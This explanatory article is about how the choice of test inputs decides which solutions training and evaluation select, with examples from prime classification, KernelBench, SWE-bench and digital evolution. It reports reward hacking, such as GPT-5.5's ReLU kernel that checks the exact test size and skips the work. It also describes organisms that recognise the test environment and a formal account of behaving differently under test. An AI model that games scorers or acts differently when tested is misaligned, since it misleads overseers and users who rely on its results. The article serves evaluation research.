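# How the choice of test inputs shapes which solutions training and evaluation select

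## How a test distribution decides which solution wins

Selection by score is any procedure that tries possible solutions to a task, scores each one, and keeps or reinforces those that score well. Examples include breeding computer programs by imitating natural evolution, training neural networks, and buying whichever AI model tops a public ranking. Almost nobody can test a solution on every input it might meet, so the score comes from a sample of inputs, and the make-up of that sample strongly influences which solution wins. A poor solution can win because the sample contains few of the inputs on which it fails.

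To make this exact, start with a set of possible inputs: numbers to classify, photographs to label, questions to answer. The solutions under comparison are the candidates, and a candidate can be a program, a neural network or a whole AI model. A scorer assigns a number s(f, x) between 0 and 1 to candidate f on input x. For a question with one right answer, that is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Finally, the test distribution D gives the probability of drawing each input when someone scores the candidates. The expected score of f is its average score over draws from D:

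J_D(f) = E[s(f, x)], with x drawn from D, which equals the sum over all x of D(x) · s(f, x)

In practice testers draw n inputs and average the scores on those, which gives an estimate of J_D(f). Candidates with a high estimate survive.

Biological evolution fits the formula, at least in the model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 2007. Feldman (2011) sets out a slightly generalised version in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*. An organism's mechanism is a function from conditions to behaviour, and its fitness is its average agreement with an ideal function over the conditions that arise. Each step produces a pool of mutants and estimates their fitness from a limited number of sampled conditions. A clearly fitter mutant survives if there is one, and otherwise a roughly equal one does. In machine learning, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues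 (2020) use the same average in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, but with a loss instead of a score. They describe the usual training pipeline as picking a predictor that approximately minimises expected loss over the training distribution. Gradient training does this by making small adjustments to the network's parameters, each of which lowers the loss on some sampled examples. On a leaderboard, people make the selection, and *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes competitive leaderboard climbing as the main way machine learning has advanced.

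### Why rare inputs hardly count

Suppose candidates f and g get the same score on every input outside some region R, and that D gives R a total probability of p. Outside R the scores cancel, which leaves

J_D(f) − J_D(g) = the sum over x in R of D(x) · [s(f, x) − s(g, x)]

Each bracket lies between −1 and 1, and the weights D(x) add up to p, so the two expected scores differ by at most p. A candidate that fails completely on one input in a thousand loses at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a small advantage on other inputs is enough to make up for that.

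That bound concerns the expected score, but a finite sample may contain no input from R. Each independent draw misses R with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, a test set of 1,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of missing R entirely and giving f and g identical scores. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 inputs.

The same expression sits at the heart of a reassuring theorem. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, consider data that a short program has labelled, and ask about the shortest neural network that fits all of it, where "shortest" means that the network's parameters take the fewest symbols to write down. Two networks that disagree on a region of probability ε agree on n independent samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. There are only so many short networks, so with enough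 samples it becomes very unlikely that any such pair agrees on all the data by luck. The shortest fitting network must then match the true program except on a region of probability below ε. (The proof covers the shortest network, which one could find only by brute-force search; it does not cover networks that come out of gradient training.)

But ε is a probability under the distribution that supplied the training data. The theorem gives no guarantee for inputs that this distribution rarely or never produces. When candidates fit the sample equally well, the choice between them depends on something other than the task, often simplicity. In a small example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the task is to recognise strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training set contains two such strings. A rule that just lists the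 two strings can be shorter than the general rule.

The distribution can also determine whether selection reaches a good solution at all. A conjunction is a rule such as "respond only if a, b and c all hold". Mutation and selection can evolve conjunctions efficiently when conditions arise uniformly at random. Feldman proves that with right-or-wrong scoring, no mutation scheme can do this under every distribution, because under some distributions a feasible number of fitness estimates cannot distinguish the conjunction from a constant function. If scoring instead gives partial credit through a quadratic loss, conjunctions can evolve under every distribution.

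### A worked example: recognising primes

There are 78,498 primes between 1 and 1,000,000. If testers draw numbers uniformly from that range, a program that answers "not prime" to everything is right on the other 921,502 numbers, or 92.15%. A program that runs a real primality test, but has a flaw that makes it wrong on 10% of primes and 10% of non-primes, scores lower, at 90%.

Testing on more numbers makes this worse. On 100 random numbers, the real test comes out ahead by luck about one time in four, but on 10,000 it almost never does.

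If half the inputs are primes, the constant program falls to 50% and the real test stays at 90%. In general, if primes make up a share q of the inputs, the constant program scores 1 − q, so the two programs tie at q = 10%. Changing only the upper end of the range can change which program wins. Primes are 12.3% of the numbers up to 10,000, so the real test wins, but only 9.6% of the numbers up to 100,000, so the constant program wins.

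Balancing primes and non-primes in the test set is not enough to rule out a wrong solution. A filter that answers "prime" unless the number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 can still score well, because it rejects most non-primes and accepts every prime except those four.

| Inputs, from 1 to 1,000,000 | Always "not prime" | Small-factor filter | Real test with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | **92.2%** | 85.0% | 90.0% |
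| Half primes, half non-primes | 50.0% | **91.9%** | 90.0% |
| Only numbers not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 65.7% | 34.3% | **90.0%** |

Each of the three test distributions selects a different program. Balancing the classes rules out the constant program and favors the filter. The filter misclassifies numbers such as 143, which is 11 × 13, but these are still too rare among the non-primes to lower its score much. For someone who only needs to classify small, ordinary numbers, the filter may be the better choice.

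Neural networks do learn the constant program, which never answers "prime". Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, trained a network on the first million integers and gave errors on primes extra weight, which changes the average loss in the same way as drawing primes more often. At a weight of 3, the network found 0% of the primes and 100% of the non-primes. At 5 it began to find primes, and between 7 and 25 the results barely changed. Assuming that non-primes had a weight of 1, a weight of 3 is equivalent to raising the share of primes from 8% to about 20%. *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) cites an earlier deep-learning experiment that identified only about one prime in a thousand. The range of 24-bit numbers has 1,077,871 primes among 16,777,216 integers, so the constant program would score 93.6% on it.

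Lee and Kim's main result is a network that recognises over 99% of primes and 79% of non-primes between one and three million. On uniform inputs its accuracy is about 80%, lower than the 93% of the constant program, which always answers "not prime". The network also seems to be filtering out numbers with small factors. Rejecting every multiple of 2, 3 and 5 and accepting the rest would catch all the primes in that range and reject about 79% of the non-primes. The network received each number as a position in a 150 × 150 × 150 grid, and one coordinate was the remainder after division by 150, which is enough to determine divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. Its false positives were notably semi-primes (products of two primes), which is consistent with such a filter. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and running the network only on non-primes with no factor below 7 would settle whether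 it is correct.

### Three routes to a shortcut, and a different kind of fault

The constant program and the filter are both shortcuts, meaning candidates that score well on the test distribution without doing the intended task in general. A distinguishing input is one on which a shortcut and the intended solution receive different scores. A distribution can favour shortcuts in three ways, all of which depend on what happens to the distinguishing inputs.

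The distribution may leave out the inputs that would show a solution is wrong. Chatterjee and Sudijono point out that when a network is learning to identify primes and every training number is composite, the shortest network that fits the data is the constant 0, which is wrong for every prime.

A distribution can also include the distinguishing inputs but contain far more inputs on which the shortcut works. When integers are sampled uniformly from a large range, for example, composites far outnumber primes. Similarly, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so recognising grass is usually enough to label them correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that label cows correctly in a typical landscape but fail when the cow is on a beach.

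The remaining route is a pattern across the inputs that reveals the answer. If a list of test numbers alternates between primes and non-primes, a program that alternates its answers can score 100% without reading the numbers. (The formula still applies, but x stands for the whole list and D for a distribution over lists.) Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated such a pattern in a small experiment with images of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A standard network learned the positions, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes could appear elsewhere.

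D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shortcuts that score better than the intended solution from shortcuts that only tie with it. Their example of the first is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement that may not be visible in the picture, so a network that ignored them could not get the best score. The second case, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, is one where nothing in the pipeline favours the intended solution over the shortcut. Ties are easier to fix, because a modest number of inputs that distinguish the two solutions will break them.

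A fault in the scorer is a separate problem from the choice of test inputs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One is about GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code and favouring versions that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The scorer gave it full marks because an empty list has nothing out of order.

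The evolved program would pass that check on every possible list, so no choice of D could have exposed it, and s(f, x) has to change instead. Weimer (2013) tells the same story in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* and notes that more tests gave a better repair, but those tests must have checked something else, such as whether the output still contained the original numbers. He suggests that people who write tests ask whether an empty program could pass them. Asking this catches bad scorers with little effort, but it would not catch the small-factor filter. A correct scorer already marks that filter wrong on 143, so the tests only need to include numbers like it.

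### Why a held-out sample does not reveal the problem

The constant program matters only if someone uses it. The deployment distribution, Q, gives the probability of each input in use, so the user gets J_Q(f), with Q in place of D. A region of inputs that has probability p under D may have a much larger probability q under Q. A shortcut that fails in that region loses at most p in testing but up to q in use. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.3, a loss of 0.1 percentage points in testing can become a loss of 30 points in use.

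Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. This helped it predict pneumonia at the original hospitals but was useless at new ones.

The standard safeguard against misleading scores in machine learning is to set some data aside at random, train on the rest, and score the result on the part set aside. This works well for detecting memorisation, because a network that has memorised its training examples will fail on new ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over one hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where competitors repeatedly checked their progress on one held-out set, and a separate set, used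 only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

However, a random split gives both halves the same distribution. The constant program scores about 92% on both the training and held-out numbers, and the agreement looks like confirmation. The networks that learned the stars' positions also passed their held-out test. A held-out sample can show whether a score was luck with particular inputs, but not whether those were the right kind of inputs.

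Engineers usually use the same distribution to train several candidate models, choose the one with the best held-out score, and produce the evaluation they report. Good results at all three stages are not independent evidence, because each stage can miss the same failures. The harm is easy to overlook at the selection stage, where engineers may discard a good candidate without knowing it. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of production-grade systems that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed. The copies performed equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, validation on the training distribution is not a reliable way to choose a model for a different distribution.

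Running the final evaluation on data from another source helps only if the shortcut fails on that data, and often it does not. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined the datasets that earlier work had used to test question-answering models beyond their training data. The datasets differed vastly in how well they uncovered shortcuts, and the training and test sets largely shared the same shortcuts. Similarly, Lee and Kim's network was trained on numbers below one million and tested on numbers from one million to three million, but multiples of 2, 3 and 5 are equally common in both ranges.

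## Programs that are correct only on the inputs tested

A program that takes a shortcut can pass every test input and so score the same on correctness as a program that is right on all inputs. Whichever does better on the rest of the score is then selected. If the score also rewards speed, the shortcut has an advantage because it does less computation. Code that language models write is useful for studying this, since researchers can read the selected program and work out which missing input would have exposed the shortcut.

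### A program that does nothing

*KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, is a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a language model writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computing for neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). In each task, the model receives working code in PyTorch, a popular neural network library, and must write a kernel that produces the same output faster. A hundred tasks involve one operation, another hundred a short chain of operations, and fifty a complete network. The benchmark runs the kernel and the PyTorch code on the same randomly generated inputs. The kernel counts as correct if the two outputs match closely enough, and its speed-up is PyTorch's running time divided by its own.

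One of the single-operation tasks is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test draws a grid of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers uniformly from 0 to 1. ReLU changes none of these 1.6 billion numbers, so a kernel that returns its input gives the right output. Repeating the test with new random numbers cannot expose this kernel, because none of them will be negative. A single test with numbers from −1 to 1 would expose it.

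Zhang, Yu and colleagues report in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checks whether the input is exactly 4,096 by 393,216. If it is, the kernel returns the input unchanged. Otherwise, it runs a proper ReLU. The benchmark credited the kernel with a 374-fold speed-up, the highest on any task.

KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so the model had access to the grid size and the range of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues call the kernel deliberate reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the scoring works. They argue that the proper ReLU is there to pass any check that uses a different size. The code is consistent with that reading, but a model that treated the inputs in the prompt as part of the specification could have written the same code. The kernel gets the same score either way.

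A simple calculation would have caught this kernel without any new inputs. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's notes to a revised release of the benchmark, recommends comparing claimed speeds with the limits of the hardware. A real ReLU has to read and write 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, about 12.9 GB of traffic, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used. For a correct kernel to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second, but the benchmark's developers measured it at about 7 milliseconds on a slightly older GPU. However, this check only catches shortcuts that skip nearly all the work, because a wrong kernel that is 1.5 times faster than PyTorch would still look plausible.

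The developers' notes also describe the default inputs as draws from a normal distribution, about half of which would be negative. The ReLU code that Zhang and colleagues print draws from 0 to 1, so this task had no negative inputs despite the default. The revised release includes a function that mixes five distributions, but users have to switch it on.

### When the same test supplies the training signal

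KernelBench is also a training environment. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used 180 of its tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A kernel that failed the correctness check on randomised inputs scored 0. A kernel that passed scored

S = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time) / (kernel's running time)

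In the simpler version of the training, the model made 16 attempts at each task. The training procedure subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then made attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

In a hypothetical group of 16 attempts, 15 are correct kernels that run exactly as fast as PyTorch, and one is the ReLU shortcut. The correct kernels score 1.3 each and the shortcut scores 374.3. After the adjustment, the shortcut gets about +3.9 and each correct kernel about −0.26, so training would push the model away from all 15 correct kernels. Baronio and colleagues describe other exploits, such as copying the PyTorch code into the answer, and they added strict rules to block those. Their model's correctness rose from 56% to 82%, but this was also measured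 on randomised inputs, so a weakness in the check would affect both the training and the reported result.

### Four versions of every input

*KernelBench-Verified*, from July 2026, is a stricter way of scoring the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude and Gemini. Each model made five attempts at each task, and the fastest kernel that passed represented the model. They added hidden tests, meaning test inputs that the model writing the program does not see before scoring. A kernel now has to give the right output on four versions of each input:

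| Version of the input | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the size of the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow, and division by very small numbers |
| Negated | Reliance on positive numbers |

The negated version caught the most failures for every model and at every level of difficulty. The two rescaled versions caught some failures that negation missed. For instance, one of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is algebraically correct, but it can involve subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, within the tolerance of 0.001, but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large. Nothing suggests that this kernel was an attempt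 to exploit the test, but it passed on the original inputs, as the ReLU shortcut did.

On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one of the seven models produced a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. Zhang and colleagues also report 11.6%, which excludes six tasks that a separate correction to the speed measurement also affected. Both figures count a task if any model failed this way, so the rate for a typical model is lower.

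These failures were mostly on simple tasks: 26 of the 100 single operations, 7 of the 100 chains and 2 of the 50 complete networks. A likely reason is that layers with random weights produce some negative numbers even when all their inputs are positive, so a ReLU after such a layer in a longer program still receives negative numbers.

### Most of the lost speed had another cause

GPT-5.5 had the best average speed-up, but it fell from 1.43 under the standard scoring to 0.88 under the stricter scoring, which is slower than PyTorch on average. Most of this drop came from a fairer comparison rather than the new inputs.

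Recent NVIDIA GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices. PyTorch can use them, with slightly less precision, in a mode called TF32. One line of code turns this mode on, but KernelBench had left it off, so a kernel looked much faster than PyTorch just by using those circuits. Zhang and colleagues turned the mode on for PyTorch as well.

They report the effect of each change by level. For GPT-5.5 on chains of operations, the fairer baseline lowered the average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the new inputs lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline lowered it further, to 0.90. Because speed-ups are ratios, it is natural to divide the fall on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the new inputs account for about 38% of the fall on single operations, 5% on chains, and a little under a fifth across those 200 tasks.

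The benchmark averages speed-ups with a geometric mean, which dampens extreme values, so a 374-fold error did not have a larger effect. A model with a speed-up of 1 on 99 tasks and 374 on one has an average of only about 1.06.

### Tasks with almost nothing to compute

Better test inputs cannot fix every task. In one KernelBench task, the code replaces every positive number with 0 and later does the same to every negative number, so the output is zero for every possible input. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks like this, which GPT-5.5 solved by returning zeros, for speed-ups of 71, 34 and 235. Those answers are correct, so no hidden test could reject them, but they don't measure skill at writing kernels. They would raise the geometric mean speed-up over 100 tasks by about 14%, compared with speed-ups of 1 on the same three tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks.

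They identified the three tasks by running each task's PyTorch code on several random inputs under all four versions and finding that only these three always gave a constant output. The same check on the original inputs alone flagged more tasks, but the output of those additional tasks varied once the inputs were rescaled, so their constant output was caused by the original inputs rather than the task.

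The screening in METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) was broader. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, removed 45 of the 250 tasks. It filtered out tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, hardly changed from one random input to another, or were nearly the same all along one dimension. Since the benchmark then accepted errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returned only zeros could pass any task in the ±0.01 range.

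Different test inputs would repair only one of these two examples from METR. The first, mean(softmax(x)), can't be repaired this way because softmax turns any list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. The second, relu(x − 2), is zero for every x between 0 and 1 but positive when x is above 2, so a wider range of inputs would repair it. METR notes that better inputs or starting weights could probably fix many of the tasks it removed. The benchmark's developers later repaired most of the faulty tasks and kept some unusual ones because they reflect real use.

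### Shortcuts that passed all four versions

After both corrections, 453 kernels in Zhang and colleagues' study still ran faster than PyTorch. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read each kernel's code and judged whether it computed the right function. Both flagged the same six kernels. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the six by hand, accepted two as normal optimisations, and classed the other four as hacks.

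One of the four kernels calculates a loss, which measures how far a network's predictions are from the target answers, but it pairs the predictions with the wrong targets. The test misses this serious error because it draws predictions and targets independently at random and averages over about a billion pairs, so any pairing gives nearly the same result. All four versions of the input keep the predictions unrelated to the targets. In ordinary use, a trained network's predictions are related to its targets, so the error would show at once.

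A second hack replaces a calculation with a constant that is correct unless one of the groups in the data is empty, which never happens with the benchmark's random inputs. Another starts a network from zeros instead of the original's random values. By the end of a 512-step sequence, the difference is too small to detect.

The remaining case is more debatable. The task is to multiply a long row of numbers and record the running product. GPT-5.5's kernel stops multiplying when the product becomes too small to represent and rounds to zero, then fills the rest of the row with zeros. From the code Zhang and colleagues print, this looks correct for ordinary finite inputs, because a product that has reached zero stays there. But the 4.3-fold speed-up depends on the test distribution. Numbers between 0 and 1 shrink the product to zero early in the row, which lets the kernel skip most of the work,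 and the benchmark measures speed only on the original inputs.

For these four tasks, Zhang and colleagues removed the input-generating code and the exact sizes from the prompt, leaving a description of each input's dimensions. They call this input-blind generation. The models then wrote new kernels, and none of the four hacks came back. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so four kernels are weak evidence for the method in general. Withholding the exact sizes also makes kernels harder to optimize, since much of their speed comes from tailoring the code to sizes known in advance.

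More than four wrong kernels probably survived. Claude alone flagged eight others, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over edge cases such as how a kernel handles invalid numbers.

### Which inputs must a program handle?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a much larger problem with KernelBench: it overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They took three kernels for each single-operation task and asked OpenAI's model o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each flaw it found. They then checked the tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project, the AI CUDA Engineer. (Writing tests to expose flaws in particular programs is a powerful technique, and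 a later section covers it.)

Zhu and colleagues' 31 points and Zhang and colleagues' 14% are not comparable, because Zhu and colleagues counted kernels from one system, while Zhang and colleagues counted tasks on which any of seven models failed. The two teams also disagreed about what a kernel should be able to do. Zhu and colleagues varied the inputs' size and memory layout as well as their values. For example, one kernel that KernelBench had accepted reads memory that does not contain valid data if there are more parallel threads than numbers to process.

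Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the sizes fixed. A kernel that always loops over exactly 64 channels can run faster than one that allows any number, and human engineers write such kernels too. Such a kernel is fine for someone who runs one network with 64 channels, but wrong for a general-purpose library. Varying only the sizes would also have missed the ReLU shortcut, which computes ReLU correctly on every size except the one in the prompt.

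### More tests for ordinary programs

The same weakness affects tests of everyday code. HumanEval, released in 2021, is a set of 164 short Python problems that became a standard benchmark for language models. In 2023 Liu and colleagues added many more tests to the same problems and called the result HumanEval+. Pass rates fell because some solutions had worked only on the original tests. Some models also changed places in the ranking, because they differed in how many of these solutions they had produced.

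In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report an average of 9.6 tests per problem in their dataset based on HumanEval and 764.1 in the one based on HumanEval+. They wanted five solutions of differing quality for each problem, and measured quality by the share of tests a solution passed. With the smaller test sets, they could not always find five solutions with different scores. The tests could not distinguish between some programs that behaved differently.

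They also had language models write new tests and checked whether those tests ranked the best of the five solutions first. With ten tests per problem, DeepSeek-R1 identified the best HumanEval+ solution 83.8% of the time, and with more tests this rose to 91.6%. Two smaller models stopped improving at around 20 tests, which suggests that their extra tests mostly repeated what the earlier ones had covered. Coverage, meaning how much of the range of relevant inputs has a real chance of appearing in the test, matters more than the number of tests, and many similar tests may add little to it.

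Zhu and colleagues describe an incorrect patch that one more test would have caught. The task is from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems reported by users of open-source software, and it requires making a curve-fitting function cope with missing data. The test deletes both the x and y values of the same five points. A patch from an IBM system passed by removing the missing x values and the missing y values separately, which works when they belong to the same points. But if one point lacks only its x value and another lacks only its y value, the remaining values are paired incorrectly, and the patch fits a curve to the wrong points.

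According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, wrong patches passed the tests on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human engineers had checked. This inflated scores by only about 2%, but it put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

### Training on better tests

In reinforcement learning, weak tests do the most harm on hard problems. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If a model solves an easy problem in 90 of 100 attempts, the tests accept 90 correct programs and 1 wrong one. If it solves a hard problem in 10 of 100, they accept 10 correct programs and 9 wrong ones, so nearly half of the programs that training reinforces are wrong.

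*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) presents HardTests, a collection of 26,600 competitive-programming problems, and a method for writing better tests. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a later paper on the same subject, describes the method. A language model writes some test inputs directly and also writes programs that generate many more. Other programs check that the inputs obey the problem's rules, and a known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. This greatly improves the coverage and accuracy of the tests compared with only asking a model for inputs.

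The new tests raised precision and recall by about 11 percentage points each. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding when the tests are better at catching subtle bugs. But because precision and recall improved together, the result does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting more wrong programs and how much from accepting more correct ones.

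Adding tests can lower recall if some of them are faulty, because a program normally has to pass every test and one bad test can reject a correct solution. If 1% of tests are bad, a set of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 98 has a 63% chance. *CodeContests+* (2025) shows that bad tests can be far more common than that. It revises CodeContests, an existing collection of competitive-programming problems, using programs that check whether each test input is valid. Only 67.1% of the original collection's 1.18 million automatically generated tests passed this check. A correct program could reasonably crash on an invalid input, such as an empty list in a problem whose input should contain at least one number. The largest version of the revised collection averages 98 tests per problem, all of which passed the check.

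### Tests that reject correct programs

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 found large numbers of faulty tests, but most of the faults had nothing to do with coverage.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, none of which o3 had solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. In one case, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was described.

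These are faults in the scorer or the task description, so adding inputs would not help. KernelBench can make the same kind of error if its numerical tolerance is too strict. Summing a million numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, so at a tolerance of 0.0001 the benchmark rejects some valid kernels. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speed-up rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because most of the rejected kernels were slow.

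OpenAI chose its 138 problems from among model failures, which also made shallow tests hard to find. Models tend to pass tests that accept incomplete solutions, so problems with such tests are less likely to appear among the failures. The audit provides good evidence that SWE-bench Verified rejects correct solutions, but little evidence of how often it accepts wrong ones.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have tests that check too little of the requested feature. The benchmark is a harder successor to SWE-bench, and the best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the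 benchmark is faulty. Other causes include overly strict tests and vague or misleading task descriptions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set posted online, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

Only the tests that check too little are a coverage problem. The agent review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. This may be because a wrongly rejected solution leaves a failed test for a reviewer to examine, whereas noticing a shallow test requires the reviewer to think of the missing input.

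## Solutions that exploit patterns in the test or recognise it

Some shortcuts depend on a pattern in the test inputs, such as their order or a feature they all share but real inputs lack. Adding more test inputs does not expose such a shortcut if the new inputs have the same pattern.

### Food and poison in turn

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied why neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. They evolved small networks, each controlling a simulated organism that met items one at a time and had to eat the nutritious ones and ignore the poisonous ones. The network's inputs were a signal for the item in front of the organism, a reward signal after it ate something nutritious, and a punishment signal after it ate poison. The set of poisonous items changed at random between generations, so evolution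 could not build the answers into the wiring. The network was supposed to learn which items to eat during its lifetime by changing the strength of its connections.

Lehman and colleagues report that some networks scored very well even though they had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input, including the signals for which item was present. This odd wiring prompted a closer look, which revealed that food and poison had always strictly alternated. The networks had evolved to reverse their most recent reward, so they alternately ate one item and ignored the next.

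This shortcut probably scored higher than real learning. In the published design, a lifetime has 120 encounters with eight different items, four of them poisonous. A network that learned by tasting everything once would eat four poisonous items. If safe and poisonous items alternated, a network that just ate every other item, in step with the pattern, would make one or two mistakes at the start and none afterwards.

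In the published version, the researchers fixed the problem by presenting each simulated day's two nutritious and two poisonous items in random order. A network that alternates between eating and ignoring is then right only half the time on average. A weak pattern remains, because an item that follows a nutritious one on the same day is poisonous two times in three. But even a network that kept a perfect count of the day's items, without identifying any of them, would get at most 71% right. A network that has learned the items can get nearly all right, so selection now favours learning.

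### Organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested

Shuffling works when the pattern is in the order of the inputs. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution with self-copying computer programs, ran into a harder case, which Lehman and colleagues also recount. (It is a first-hand anecdote, without published measurements.)

Ofria wanted to know how these digital organisms evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. But they could also evolve to perform tasks that made their code run faster, and so replicate faster. To study resistance to mutation separately, he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. The system measured how quickly each new mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent, and returned the rest to the population.

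Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, and then started to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating when they received them. They looked slow in the test, so they passed, and then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism can do this without a random number generator, for example by performing a task only when one of its inputs is an odd number.

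Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability p each time it runs. It fails the test only if it performs the task during the test run, so it passes with probability 1 − p, or half the time at p = 1/2. If the task doubles the replication rate, the survivors at p = 1/2 replicate about 1.5 times as fast as their parents on average. Exact copies of the survivors contain no new mutation, so they do not trigger another test.

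These organisms behave the same way in the test and the main environment, so they don't need to distinguish the two. The weakness is that the system samples a variable behaviour only once. Testing each mutant ten times would cut the pass rate at p = 1/2 to about one in a thousand, but an organism with p = 1/10 would still pass 35% of the time and keep a smaller advantage.

The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms no longer had a separate test to recognise. Getting lucky once was no longer enough either, because an organism could not benefit from replicating faster without the system measuring it.

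### A candidate as two functions

Ofria's first set of organisms illustrates a general problem. Any candidate f can be written as two functions, a and b, and a classifier c that chooses between them:

f(x) = a(x) if c(x) = "test", and b(x) if c(x) = "real use"

Let D be the test distribution and Q the deployment distribution. If the classifier is always right, then J_D(f) = J_D(a) and J_Q(f) = J_Q(b). Replacing b with any other function, however bad, leaves the test score J_D(f) unchanged, so the test constrains only what the candidate does on test inputs.

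Under this argument, either of the two functions could be the bad one. In the ReLU shortcut from the previous section, c checked whether the input had the exact size used in the test, a skipped the calculation, and b did it properly.

Real classifiers make mistakes. Let t be the share of test inputs that c labels "test", and u the share of real inputs that it labels "test". If t is 95%, u is 5%, a never misbehaves, and b misbehaves 20% of the time, the candidate misbehaves on 1% of test inputs (5% × 20%) and 19% of real ones (95% × 20%).

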